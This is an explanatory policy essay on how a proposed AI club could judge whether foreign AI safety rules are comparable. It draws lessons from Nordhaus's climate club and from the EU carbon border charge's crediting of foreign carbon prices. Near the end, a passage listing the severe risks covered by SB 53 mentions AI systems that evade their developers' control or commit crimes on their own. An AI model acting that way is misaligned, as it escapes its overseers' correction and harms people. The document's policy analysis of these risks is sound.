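# Judging whether a foreign country's AI safety rules are comparable enough for club access

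## Clubs, border adjustment and the question of comparable AI rules

Several researchers have proposed AI clubs, which are groups of states that reserve certain benefits for members and for outsiders whose AI safety rules the club accepts as good enough. The benefit could be permission to sell AI services in members' markets, or to buy from members the advanced chips used to train AI models. Before granting or refusing access, the club has to decide whether a foreign country's regime (its laws, regulators, enforcement and recognised standards taken together) achieves about as much as the club's own. A finding that it does is a finding of comparability. The adjudicator is whoever makes the finding, which could be one importing government, a committee of members or an international body.

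Climate policy has a similar problem, but emissions charges make the comparison much easier. A government that makes its own steelmakers pay for their emissions can compare that charge per tonne with what a foreign steelmaker paid. AI risk has no equivalent price. One country may require safety tests before a release, another may only require the developer to publish a plan, and a third may leave everything to the courts. There is no obvious common scale for comparing these approaches.

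### Regulatory arbitrage

The main reason to care about foreign rules is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or structuring an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. For example, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. But copyright is territorial, and Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out in *AI regulation* (2025) that nobody yet knows whether EU copyright law covers training that takes place elsewhere. A developer that wants to train a language model on copyrighted text and sell it in Europe therefore has a reason to train it somewhere else, such as the United States. Google did something similar with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where it could plead fair use, and showed snippets to readers in the EU, where the scanning might have infringed copyright.

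A developer can also choose where to release its models. Apple and Meta have held new models back from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. Withholding models differs from regulatory arbitrage but puts similar pressure on the regulator.

How often developers relocate to avoid regulation is unclear. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns of developers moving to places with fewer restrictions but names none that has done so, and Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion fairly rare even among digital firms. They attribute this to governments' ability to apply their laws to conduct abroad, as the EU does in the AI Act for any provider whose system affects the EU market.

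An extended law still affects only developers who want European customers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a proposal for a US-led AI club, starts from the idea that if lax regulation in one place can end in a global catastrophe, every state has a stake in the others' rules. The lax state may have little reason to change, because it gains the jobs and exports while other countries bear part of the harm. Lancieri and colleagues describe Ireland's efforts to attract technology companies in roughly these terms.

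### Nordhaus's climate club

Economists call this free riding, or enjoying a public good without contributing to its cost. The best-known design for a club to stop it comes from climate economics. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts from a simple model in which each country considers only the harm to itself, so it sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from one more tonne of CO2 multiplied by its own share of world output. The average of these prices, weighted by country size, is the efficient price times the sum of the squared shares. With ten equal countries, that sum is ten times 0.1 squared, so the average price is a tenth of the efficient price. With real national incomes, it is about 12 per cent.

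Voluntary treaties do little better in the model. As more countries join, the price they jointly want rises further above what any of them would choose alone, so each gains more by quitting. When all countries are alike, the only stable groups have two or three members.

Nordhaus's remedy is to penalise outsiders. Members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, for instance $25 a tonne, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his example, the United States is deciding whether to join, the other high-income countries are already members, and the tariff is 4 per cent. Without the tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. With it, staying out costs the country $15.6 billion in trade, while joining brings a trade gain of $36.7 billion because the United States then levies the tariff on those still outside. Overall, joining leaves it $44.1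 billion better off than staying out. In his simulations of 15 world regions, none joined without a tariff, but at $25 a tonne all of them joined when the tariff was 2 per cent or more.

Nordhaus generously assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments have already amended trade law to permit the tariff. Since the trade effects in the American example are several times larger than the climate effects, retaliation could undo much of the benefit. He offers the numbers as an extended illustration, not a treaty proposal, and warns that such a scheme could damage open trade.

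The structure of Nordhaus's climate club carries over to AI, above all the need for an entry test. Without one, countries could declare themselves members, escape the tariff on outsiders and go on free riding. Nordhaus's club admits only countries whose carbon price is at or above a minimum, whether they reach it by a tax, a cap-and-trade scheme or a mixture. He wants a sharp line because a graded penalty would tempt countries to settle for partial compliance. An AI club could also draw a sharp line, but it would have no number like the carbon price to base it on.

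His results also show the risk of setting the bar very high. At a target carbon price of $100 a tonne, some countries stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. The cost of membership rises steeply with the target but the penalty for staying out does not, so past some point countries prefer the penalty. An AI club with very demanding standards could well have the same problem.

### Border adjustments, bans and export controls

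Nordhaus's tariff penalises a country for staying outside the club, whereas a border adjustment offsets weaker rules in the place where a good was produced. For carbon, the charge equals the domestic carbon price times the emissions released in making the product. The working example is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which taxes what *A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution* (Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag, 2026) describes as emissions embedded in imports. Such a charge is proportional to the gap between the two countries' rules, so halving the gap halves the charge. It also applies only to traded goods and services. Nordhaus observes that the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would barely affect American coal plants. A charge on imported AI services would likewise miss a model that its developer uses only at home.

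A ban stops the product at the border instead of imposing a charge on it. The EU AI Act already bars non-compliant AI systems from the EU market. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likens the Act to a scheme in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

Unlike a tariff, an export control restricts what members sell to outsiders. If members control the supply of something outsiders need, they can put pressure on even a developer with no customers in the club. The drawback is that a country that refuses to sell chips loses the revenue. Nordhaus took care to avoid this problem in his model, where members profit from levying the tariff and so can be relied on to keep levying it. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, add that controls encourage smuggling and have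 sped up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips.

### What an AI club could withhold

Market access is the most familiar lever. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) calls for an International AI Organization under which certified states would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified states.

Authors write about chips more than any other lever. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parties would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with safeguards set by an international agency. Belfield fears "compute havens", states whose weak rules attract developers as tax havens attract money. He thinks chips suit export controls because very few companies can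 make them and they become obsolete too quickly to be worth stockpiling. He estimates that AI chips of this kind make up under 1 per cent of all high-end chips, so most of the chip trade would continue as before.

Under a chip ban alone, a developer in an excluded country could still rent computing power from a data centre in a member state, so O'Keefe would extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how cloud providers could enforce the rules by refusing service to developers who break them or lack a licence. Heim, Fist and colleagues think the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because the work would otherwise move to countries without it.

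The club could also withhold models. O'Keefe proposes controlling the weights (the learned parameters of a trained model) of high-risk models and offering poorer members subsidised access to finished models as a reward for joining. He worries that a state could take the shared assets and then defect. The danger is greater for weights than for chips, because a government can stop future chip shipments but cannot take back weights it has already shared.

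Shared research differs from other club benefits because withholding safety knowledge from a country with poor safety rules seems unlikely to make anyone safer. Government AI safety institutes (AISIs) could pass test methods and findings only to club members, and some treaty proposals include a joint laboratory. But *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) treats wide sharing as a way to reduce arbitrage, because institutes that agree on reasonable standards leave developers fewer weak ones to exploit.

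### What exists in December 2026

All of these clubs are proposals. As of December 2026, no group of states is known to run an AI club with a formal test of comparability. The EU keeps non-compliant AI systems off its market, but it judges the system and its provider, not the country they come from. The White House Accord and the Paris Call, both from the autumn of 2026, are voluntary.

The United States sorts countries when it controls chip exports, but not by their safety rules. The closest it came to a general scheme was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days. The rule covered model weights as well as chips. It split the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Poland, Portugal and Greece faced stricter licensing than other EU members. According to Calcara and Meyers, the sorting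 was meant to reflect whether a country could stop chips from being smuggled to places such as China or Russia. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. That December, the president said he would let Nvidia sell its nearly cutting-edge H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues for making chip exports conditional on safety, takes the diffusion rule as a sign that governments are willing to tie access to verifiable compliance. The rule does show this, but the compliance at issue concerned smuggling. Calcara and Meyers find American policy pulled between national security, industrial advantage and dealmaking, none of which gives a country credit for regulating its developers well. They mention a "club" of the EU, the United States and other democracies only as a future possibility, and it would deal with industrial and economic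 security.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

A club could demand identical rules, equivalent outcomes or comparable effort, and the choice decides who gets in. The clearest illustration is about shrimp.

American law bans imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles, unless the US government has certified the exporting country. American trawlers use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the net. In the 1990s, US officials in practice expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme. Malaysia and other exporters complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the United States was applying the ban in a discriminatory way. The State Department then loosened its guidelines. A country that does not require the devices can now be certified if it shows that it enforces a programme that protects turtles comparably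 well. The Appellate Body accepted this version in 2001. In a passage reproduced by IATP, a trade policy institute, it distinguished between demanding "essentially the same program" and demanding one "comparable in effectiveness".

So a country without the devices fails a test of identical rules but may still pass a test of equivalent outcomes. A test of effort can give a different result from either. The same American law allows certification of a country whose fishing grounds pose no risk to turtles, and such a country passes the outcomes test without making any effort.

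The AI counterpart is a state with no frontier developer, meaning a company whose models are at or near the most capable of their time. Such a state has a clean outcome record even though it may have no safety law. If a developer moves there to escape stricter rules, which is the problem a club exists to deal with, that record is no longer useful evidence. An effort test would reveal the missing law. Nordhaus's carbon price is closer to an effort test than to an outcome test, since two countries that both charge $25 a tonne may cut their emissions by very different amounts. But effort can be wasted, and a club that rewarded budgets and staff numbers would encourage countries to increase both without necessarily making AI safer.

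Under the equivalent-outcomes version of comparability, a foreign country's rules may differ in kind from the club's own as long as they achieve about as much. This version leaves foreign governments the most freedom and fits the WTO's wording. It is hard to apply to AI because the outcome a club cares about most is the absence of a catastrophe, which can't be counted the way an observer on a trawler counts turtles.

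### Four measures and five criteria

A club therefore needs a proxy for safety that it can examine. The four main candidates are the legal text; enforcement records, which show what regulators have inspected, punished or stopped; the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves; and developer practice verified by someone other than the developer. Governments seeking access will also point to governance indices, which score whole countries, and to companies' published safety commitments. Five criteria help in judging any of these.

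The measure should track actual risk. Regulators often use the computing power used to train a model as a proxy for its capabilities because, as Belfield explains, they tend to learn those capabilities only after training. If developers find ways to build more capable models with less computing power, the risk grows while the threshold stays the same.

The basis for comparison should also be observable from abroad. Anyone can read a published statute, but a company's internal practices are harder to observe. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that cloud providers could probably identify the type of job a customer was running and how much computing power it used. They could not tell whether the customer had run a particular safety evaluation unless they had direct access to its code and data. A foreign adjudicator is even further removed from the customer than the cloud provider is.

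An adjudicator can easily overlook whether a practice comes from the state's rules or from the company. When the EU required USB-C charging, Apple put the connector on its new iPhones worldwide. An adjudicator who inspected phones in a country with no charger law would find full compliance and might credit the local government, even though the cause was the EU's rule and Apple's wish to make one product. An AI company's good safety practices can likewise come from foreign rules and its own business preferences, and the company can drop them without any government changing its rules.

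A comparability assessment also needs to resist gaming, because the government under review and its developers both want a favourable finding and have little reason to volunteer bad news. O'Keefe concedes that states may be lenient toward their national champions, and such leniency does not appear in the text of their laws.

Updating quickly matters because AI models and rules both change while the adjudicator is still working. The nuclear precedent is discouraging because the International Atomic Energy Agency, on which Belfield bases his own agency, did not agree its standard terms for inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

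## How the EU's carbon border charge credits foreign carbon prices and nothing else

Under CBAM, the EU's carbon border charge, officials already have to decide how much credit foreign producers deserve for the rules they face at home, much as an AI club would. They give credit only for carbon prices. If a Turkish steel plant has paid its government for the carbon dioxide it emitted, the EU deducts that payment from the border charge. If the government has instead ordered the plant to install a more efficient furnace, the EU deducts nothing for the order. The furnace can still lower the charge, because the charge depends on how much the plant emits. Much of the argument about whether CBAM treats foreign policies fairly is about whether that indirect reduction is enough.

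### From tonnes to certificates

The EU's carbon border charge, CBAM, grew out of its carbon market. Power stations and heavy industry in the EU must hand in one allowance for every tonne of CO2 they emit. The EU limits the number of allowances, and trading sets their price. For years the EU gave its steel and cement makers most of their allowances free, because their foreign rivals may have no such cost. The EU created the border charge to replace those free allowances (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). The charge has applied since January 2026 to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

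An importer first needs a figure for embedded emissions. Suppose it buys 500 tonnes of steel from a plant that releases 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, counting emissions from precursors such as pig iron. The shipment has 1,000 tonnes of embedded emissions. The figure can come from the plant's own data, which an accredited verifier must check, or from the Commission's published default values. The defaults include a mark-up, so a fairly clean plant gets a lower figure by reporting its own data.

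The importer then buys one certificate for each tonne. The price follows the average auction price of EU allowances, so an imported tonne costs about as much as a European one. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027, as Silva reports in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (2026). By December 2026, the charge had been in force for eleven months, but the EU had not yet sold any certificates. The first declarations are due in September 2027, according to *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM*, a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

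Importers do not yet owe the full amount. EU factories still receive free allowances, so charging their foreign rivals in full would favour the home industry. The EU is therefore phasing the charge in as it phases the allowances out, between 2026 and 2034 according to CDX, a compliance vendor. In the first year, the free allocation shrinks by 2.5 per cent. An importer whose steel matches the EU benchmark, the emissions level that determines the free allocation, owes certificates for 2.5 per cent of the steel's emissions. If the steel is dirtier than the benchmark, the importer also owes certificates for all emissions above it.

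### What counts as a carbon price

Article 9 of the CBAM Regulation, the 2023 law that set up the scheme, lets an importer surrender fewer certificates if the producer has effectively paid a carbon price abroad on the same emissions. The aim is to avoid charging twice for the same tonne. The law defines a carbon price as money paid under a scheme for reducing emissions, as a tax, levy or fee or through allowances, and calculated on greenhouse gases. An ordinary fuel tax does not meet that definition, even though it makes burning fuel more expensive.

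*Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) amended the EU's carbon border charge, but importers still lacked detailed rules for deducting carbon prices paid abroad. The Commission published those rules on 16 November 2026 in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). The EU took three and a half years from the original law to settle how to count carbon payments, so a club that has to compare AI safety rules should not expect to be quick.

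*EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes the conditions a foreign scheme must meet. The scheme must impose binding obligations on producers and cover the goods they sell at home as well as those they export. Carbon taxes, emissions trading and baseline-and-credit systems all qualify. In a baseline-and-credit system, a plant that misses its emissions target has to buy credits, typically from plants that beat their targets. The recognised systems include those of China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

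A place on this list lets a country's producers make a claim but does not set the amount. The importer can deduct only what the producer paid, net of free allowances, exemptions, reduced tax rates, refunds and any other compensation. Caixin stresses that in China, only allowances that companies bought with real money can count. China gives out most of its allowances free, so a Chinese steelmaker may gain very little from the listing. A plant in a baseline-and-credit system that meets its target exactly has bought no credits, so it gets no deduction.

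According to Haas, the plant's operator must document the payment in a report on the Commission's template, using emissions verification documents, payment records, allowance transactions and information on rebates. An independent certifier must then conclude with "reasonable assurance", which in auditing means high but not absolute confidence, that the producer paid the sum and calculated it correctly. The records must be kept for four years, according to HSF Kramer.

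Importers can avoid some of this work by using a default carbon price, which the Commission will publish from 2027. Those who use default values for their emissions must also use the default price. This makes sense because without verified emissions, nobody can tell how many tonnes the producer's payment covered. Importers with actual emissions data may use either the certified price or the default, and will presumably choose the higher one. This gives the Commission a reason to err on the low side when it sets default prices.

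Carbon credits also complicated the drafting of the rules. Some schemes let producers meet part of their obligation with credits from projects outside the scheme, such as tree planting. Global ELR's *European Commission publishes draft implementing rules on CBAM carbon price deductions* (2026) describes a draft under which importers could deduct the price that producers effectively paid for such credits. If a producer covered its emissions with credits at €3 a tonne, the importer could deduct €3 a tonne, even if allowances in the same scheme cost €12. The draft also capped international credits at 10 per cent, but the final regulation may set a different limit.

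### A worked example

Suppose the EU has fully phased in the charge, the certificate price is €80, and a shipment has embedded emissions of 1,000 tonnes. The plant that made the goods is in a country with a carbon market, where allowances cost €12 each and the government gives the plant 90 per cent of the allowances it needs for free.

The plant buys allowances for the other 100 tonnes and pays €1,200. Spread over all 1,000 tonnes, that is an effective carbon price of €1.20. The importer divides the €1,200 by the €80 certificate price and gets a deduction of 15 certificates, so it owes 985. In general, if E is embedded emissions, p the foreign allowance price, f the free share and P the certificate price:

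certificates owed = E × (1 − p × (1 − f) / P)

A similar plant in a country with no carbon price might face a strict efficiency standard that forces it to cut emissions for the same amount of steel to 800 tonnes. The importer would get no deduction but would owe only 800 certificates, 200 fewer than if the plant had not cut its emissions.

| Policy in the producing country | Embedded emissions (tonnes) | Carbon price paid at home | Certificates deducted | Certificates owed | Cost at the border |
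|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | €0 | 0 | 1,000 | €80,000 |
| €12 carbon price, 90% free allowances | 1,000 | €1,200 | 15 | 985 | €78,800 |
| €12 carbon price, no free allowances | 1,000 | €12,000 | 150 | 850 | €68,000 |
| Efficiency standard only | 800 | €0 | 0 | 800 | €64,000 |

The country with only a standard does best here, although it earns no credit for its policy. Its standard saves 200 certificates by cutting emissions by 20 per cent. To save as many, a country whose plant still emitted 1,000 tonnes would need an effective carbon price of €16 a tonne, with no free allowances or rebates to reduce it. The 20 per cent cut is invented, and a weak standard that cut emissions by 1 per cent would save only 10 certificates. But low foreign carbon prices also leave the importer to pay most of the bill, as Global ELR says.

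The effective price can also understate a plant's incentive to cut emissions. If the government fixes the free allocation in advance, the plant in the second row saves €12 for every tonne it cuts, because it needs to buy one fewer allowance. Its incentive is therefore ten times as strong as its effective price of €1.20 suggests. If it cut its emissions to 900 tonnes, it would need to buy no allowances and the deduction would disappear, but the importer would still owe fewer certificates, 900 instead of 985.

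So the effective price measures what the producer paid, but it is a poor measure of the producer's incentive to cut emissions. This is a defensible choice for a border charge, because the EU wants to know what costs a foreign steelmaker has already borne, and free allowances reduce those costs regardless of their effect on its incentives. Judging the quality of the country's climate policy would require a different measure.

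### Ways around the charge

The requirement that a foreign scheme cover domestic sales closes a loophole. Suppose a plant emits 10,000 tonnes a year, 1,000 of them from making steel for the EU. At €80 a tonne, that steel faces a border charge of €80,000. The plant's government could levy its own €80 a tonne only on steel exported to the EU. If the EU credited this levy, the government would collect the €80,000 instead of the EU. The steel would face the same total charge, and the plant could still emit the other 9,000 tonnes for free.

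Under the November rules, a government that wants the credit must also price the other 9,000 tonnes, which at the same rate would cost the plant another €720,000 a year. A voluntary fee on exports, the idea in the title of Patnaik and colleagues' article, would seem to fail on two counts, because it is not binding and does not apply to domestic sales.

Governments may still find ways to return the money. The rules subtract refunds and other compensation, but a provincial government could repay a steelmaker with a low-interest loan or discounted electricity without calling it a carbon rebate. A certifier can check allowance purchases against payment records, but would find it much harder to establish why a state bank offered such a low rate.

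A steel company with one clean plant and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere, which economists call resource shuffling. The embedded emissions measured at the EU border fall, but the company emits as much as before. Accurate measurement does not prevent this, because the figures for the clean plant are true.

Importers can also avoid the charge by bringing in a finished product instead of the metal. If CBAM covers steel but not steel components, a manufacturer has a reason to make the components outside the EU. On 1 December 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament reached a provisional deal to close part of this gap, as EUbusiness reports in *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). From January 2028, CBAM would also cover 417 downstream products, most of them industrial goods made largely of steel and aluminium.

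Negotiators chose products whose carbon cost is at least 5 per cent of their total cost, whose imports make up at least 10 per cent of the EU market, and whose production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2. EUbusiness puts the annual value of imports under CBAM at €111 billion before the extension and €265 billion after it. The deal also gives the EU more scope to act against circumvention, partly through better traceability. Both institutions still have to adopt it formally.

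The extension shows how much CBAM gains from having a unit of measurement. Officials can estimate the carbon cost in a steel component, compare it with the component's price and decide whether CBAM should cover the component. They may choose the wrong threshold, but they can state it as a number.

### The case for crediting more than prices

Around 80 carbon pricing instruments now cover about 28 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. Governments may regulate the other 72 per cent strictly, lightly or not at all, but none of that regulation earns a deduction from the border charge. Critics object that this rewards one policy instrument rather than climate effort. A poor country may have good reasons to prefer standards or fuel taxes, such as lacking the registries and trained verifiers that a carbon market needs.

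Goran Dominioni and Daniel Esty, in *Designing Effective Border Carbon Adjustment Mechanisms* (2023), compare four options for what a border charge could credit. They prefer to count indirect carbon prices, such as fuel taxes, as well as explicit ones, so their "effective carbon price" is broader than the carbon price the EU credits.

A fuel tax is easy to convert into a carbon price. Burning a tonne of coal releases roughly 2.4 tonnes of CO2, so a tax of €24 per tonne of coal is about €10 per tonne of CO2. If the plant in the worked example got all its emissions from coal and paid this tax on all of it, it would pay about €10,000, more than eight times as much as the plant in the carbon market with 90 per cent free allowances. The EU would deduct 125 certificates if it counted the tax, but it deducts none, while the plant in the carbon market gets a deduction of 15. This difference is hard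 to justify by the plants' costs or their incentives to burn less coal.

If the EU credited foreign fuel taxes, it would also have to subtract fuel subsidies to be accurate. A country that taxed coal at €10 per tonne of CO2 while holding down the price of gas might then have a low or even negative carbon price. The EU would also have to count the fuel taxes its own producers pay. Suppose a European plant pays €80 for an allowance and €10 in fuel tax, while its foreign rival pays only €10 in fuel tax. The European plant pays €80 more, but the EU would charge the rival only €70 if it subtracted the foreign fuel tax from the €80 certificate price without counting the European fuel tax.

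Dominioni and Esty's option takes more than adding a few taxes to the list of recognised schemes, but it is workable because fuel taxes, subsidies and carbon prices are all amounts of money that can be divided by tonnes of CO2. A ban on new coal plants or a minimum efficiency standard for furnaces involves no such payment.

In *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries Under the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2024), Anatole Boute answers the complaint about these non-price policies by arguing that they already count, because they lower the emissions on which the EU levies the charge. The plant under the efficiency standard, for example, gets no deduction but owes 200 fewer certificates.

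The reply fits the purpose of the deduction, which is to avoid charging twice for the same tonne. A plant that pays a carbon tax has already paid for each tonne it still emits. A plant under an efficiency standard has spent money to eliminate some tonnes, which nobody charges it for, but has paid nothing for the 800 tonnes that remain. European plants also have to obey efficiency rules, and they still need an allowance for every tonne they emit.

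But Boute's reply works only where a policy reduces the emissions that the EU measures. For steel and aluminium, CBAM has so far counted emissions from the production process but not those from generating the electricity the plant uses. A country that forces its power companies to switch from coal to wind may therefore raise an aluminium smelter's electricity bill considerably without changing the emissions that CBAM counts. Similarly, if a foreign plant installs a better furnace but does not report its own data, and the importer relies on default values, the furnace does not reduce the importer's charge.

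Broader climate policies do not reduce the charge either. If a government insulates homes, electrifies buses and protects forests but leaves its steelmakers alone, its steel faces the same charge as steel from a country that does none of this. That seems right if the charge is meant to equalise the cost of making steel, but wrong if it is meant to reward countries for their overall effort. The EU mostly presents CBAM as a way to equalise costs, which makes Boute's argument the stronger one, except on costs that reach producers through electricity. Trade law may still require the EU to credit more than carbon prices, since the WTO's shrimp ruling favoured accepting foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness. Russia brought a WTO complaint against CBAM in 2025.

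Boute's reply also depends on measuring a policy's results directly, which is not possible for AI safety rules. The EU counts the tonnes a plant emits, and a foreign efficiency standard that exists only on paper does not lower that count, so the EU never has to judge the standard itself.

### Turning a standard into a price

The EU could instead convert each non-price policy into an equivalent carbon price and deduct that. Suppose the efficiency standard in the worked example, which cut emissions by 200 tonnes, cost the plant €4,000, or an average of €20 per tonne. The first tonnes were cheap to cut, but the last one cost €50.

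There are at least three candidates for the equivalent carbon price:

- €50, because a carbon price at that level would have led the plant to make the same cuts.
- €20, the average cost of each tonne avoided.
- €5, the total cost divided by the 800 tonnes the plant still emits, which is closest to how CBAM spreads a carbon payment over emissions.

For 800 tonnes at a certificate price of €80, these figures give deductions of 500, 200 and 50 certificates. Boute's argument implies a deduction of zero. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the first figure measures how strict the standard is and the third measures the burden it puts on the producer. A negotiator could defend either one.

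The adjudicator would also need to know the plant's costs, which the plant's owner knows best and has an incentive to exaggerate. It would then need to estimate what the plant would have done without the standard. If the old furnace was due for replacement anyway, part of the €4,000 and part of the 200 tonnes are not due to government policy. And if the country also subsidised the new furnace, someone would have to decide how to divide the credit for the cut between the standard and the subsidy.

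Governments have been working on parts of this problem at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its Inclusive Forum on Carbon Mitigation Approaches, which began work in 2023, brings members together with developing countries to compare climate policies of all kinds. The forum has developed a common way to classify policies and record which emissions they cover. It has also worked on methods for estimating how much policies reduce emissions, and studied how to measure the carbon intensity of individual products.

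The forum is not known to have produced an agreed rate for converting standards, bans or subsidies into a carbon price. Part of the reason is political, since any such rate would make some countries' policies look weak, and governments joined to share information, not to be ranked. But technical obstacles would remain even if governments accepted being ranked. A model might estimate that a national efficiency standard avoids 5 million tonnes of emissions a year. That estimate would help in judging whether the country is on course for its climate target, but a customs officer could not use it to work out how much of the effect belongs to one plant or one shipment of steel.

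## Whether any number could do for AI what the carbon price does

AI safety has neither of the two numbers an AI club would need to copy the EU's carbon border charge. The first is a measure of harm per unit of product, which for steel is emissions per tonne. The second is a price per unit of harm, which for carbon is the price of a tonne of CO2.

A steel plant that doubles its output with the same equipment roughly doubles its emissions, so emissions can be meaningfully measured per tonne of steel. Dividing an AI model's danger by its number of users or queries gives a figure that means very little, because the model may answer a billion harmless questions and then help one user design a pathogen. Someone who steals the model's weights can also do great damage even if the developer has never sold anything.

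There is also no single harm to price. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the severe risks covered by two sets of rules. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, AI systems that commit crimes such as theft on their own, and systems that evade their developers' control. The EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the AI Act, has a similar list but includes harmful manipulation instead of autonomous crime. To add these risks up, someone would have to decide how many cyberattacks are as bad as one loss of control. For greenhouse gases, the conversion rate comes from physics: a tonne of nitrous oxide warms the planet about as much as 270 tonnes of CO2.

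A club could still look for a sum of money to stand in for safety, such as what developers spend on complying with the rules, the expected cost of harm from their models, or what insurers charge to cover them.

### Compliance cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the most demanding version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 computing operations, it estimated €362,500 for five extra staff to run internal tests for three months, about €101,000 for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was about €824,000, or 1.34 per cent of the investment in the model. For a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power, the total rose to only about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent of the investment.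 The Future Society was arguing for strict rules, so it had reason to prefer a low figure, but its assumptions of San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation raised the estimate.

Other estimates for the EU are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 per system and up to 17 per cent of development costs. Germany's statistical office put the cost for a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. High-risk systems include hiring software, so the German figure is of little use for estimating costs for frontier models.

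Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, had several language models read New York's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, and estimate the work needed to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000. New York has since amended the act, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes its core transparency requirements as largely intact.

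Official estimates are not obviously better. The estimate for a proposed federal reporting rule on advanced models was 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) used language models to make the same estimate and got figures from 280 to 1,140 hours. It also cites a US government audit that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

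Even the percentages depend heavily on which of a model's costs are counted. The Future Society put the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations at about €2 billion, because it included the purchase of the chips. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an early version of the Californian bill, puts the cost of a training run large enough to be covered in the high tens of millions of dollars. The threshold in the final law is also 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Compliance costs of €1.4 million could therefore be 0.07 per cent of the cost of a model or about 2 per cent.

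Compliance cost would be a poor measure of safety even with better accounting. Suppose one country requires a thorough outside evaluation that costs €1 million, and another requires the same evaluation plus €4 million worth of forms that nobody reads. A club that based credit on cost would give the second country five times as much credit as the first. It would also favour places where labour is expensive. The Future Society notes that San Francisco salaries are usually two to three times European ones.

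Useful laws can also cost very little. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, said that most AI companies already did most of what it required, and that its purpose was to remove the incentive to cut corners. If he is right, the act adds almost nothing to a careful developer's costs, and a club that counted only added costs would give New York almost no credit for it. A carbon payment is also a cost, but the EU can compare it with the tonnes emitted, while a club has no similar count to compare with a safety budget.

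### Expected harm

Expected harm, the probability of damage multiplied by its size, is much closer to what a club cares about. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected loss rises to $24 million.

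The first two sets of numbers are invented, but the method is the same. The researchers began with estimates for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine human experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other kinds of attack, language models simulated the experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

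In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare human experts with language models, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times those of the models. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities but disagreed on quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, which have no natural upper limit. Errors also multiply. If each of the four factors is twice as high as it should be, the result is sixteen times too high.

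The estimates become more uncertain as the AI becomes more capable, so they are least reliable for the models a club would worry about most. They also leave out new defences and new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

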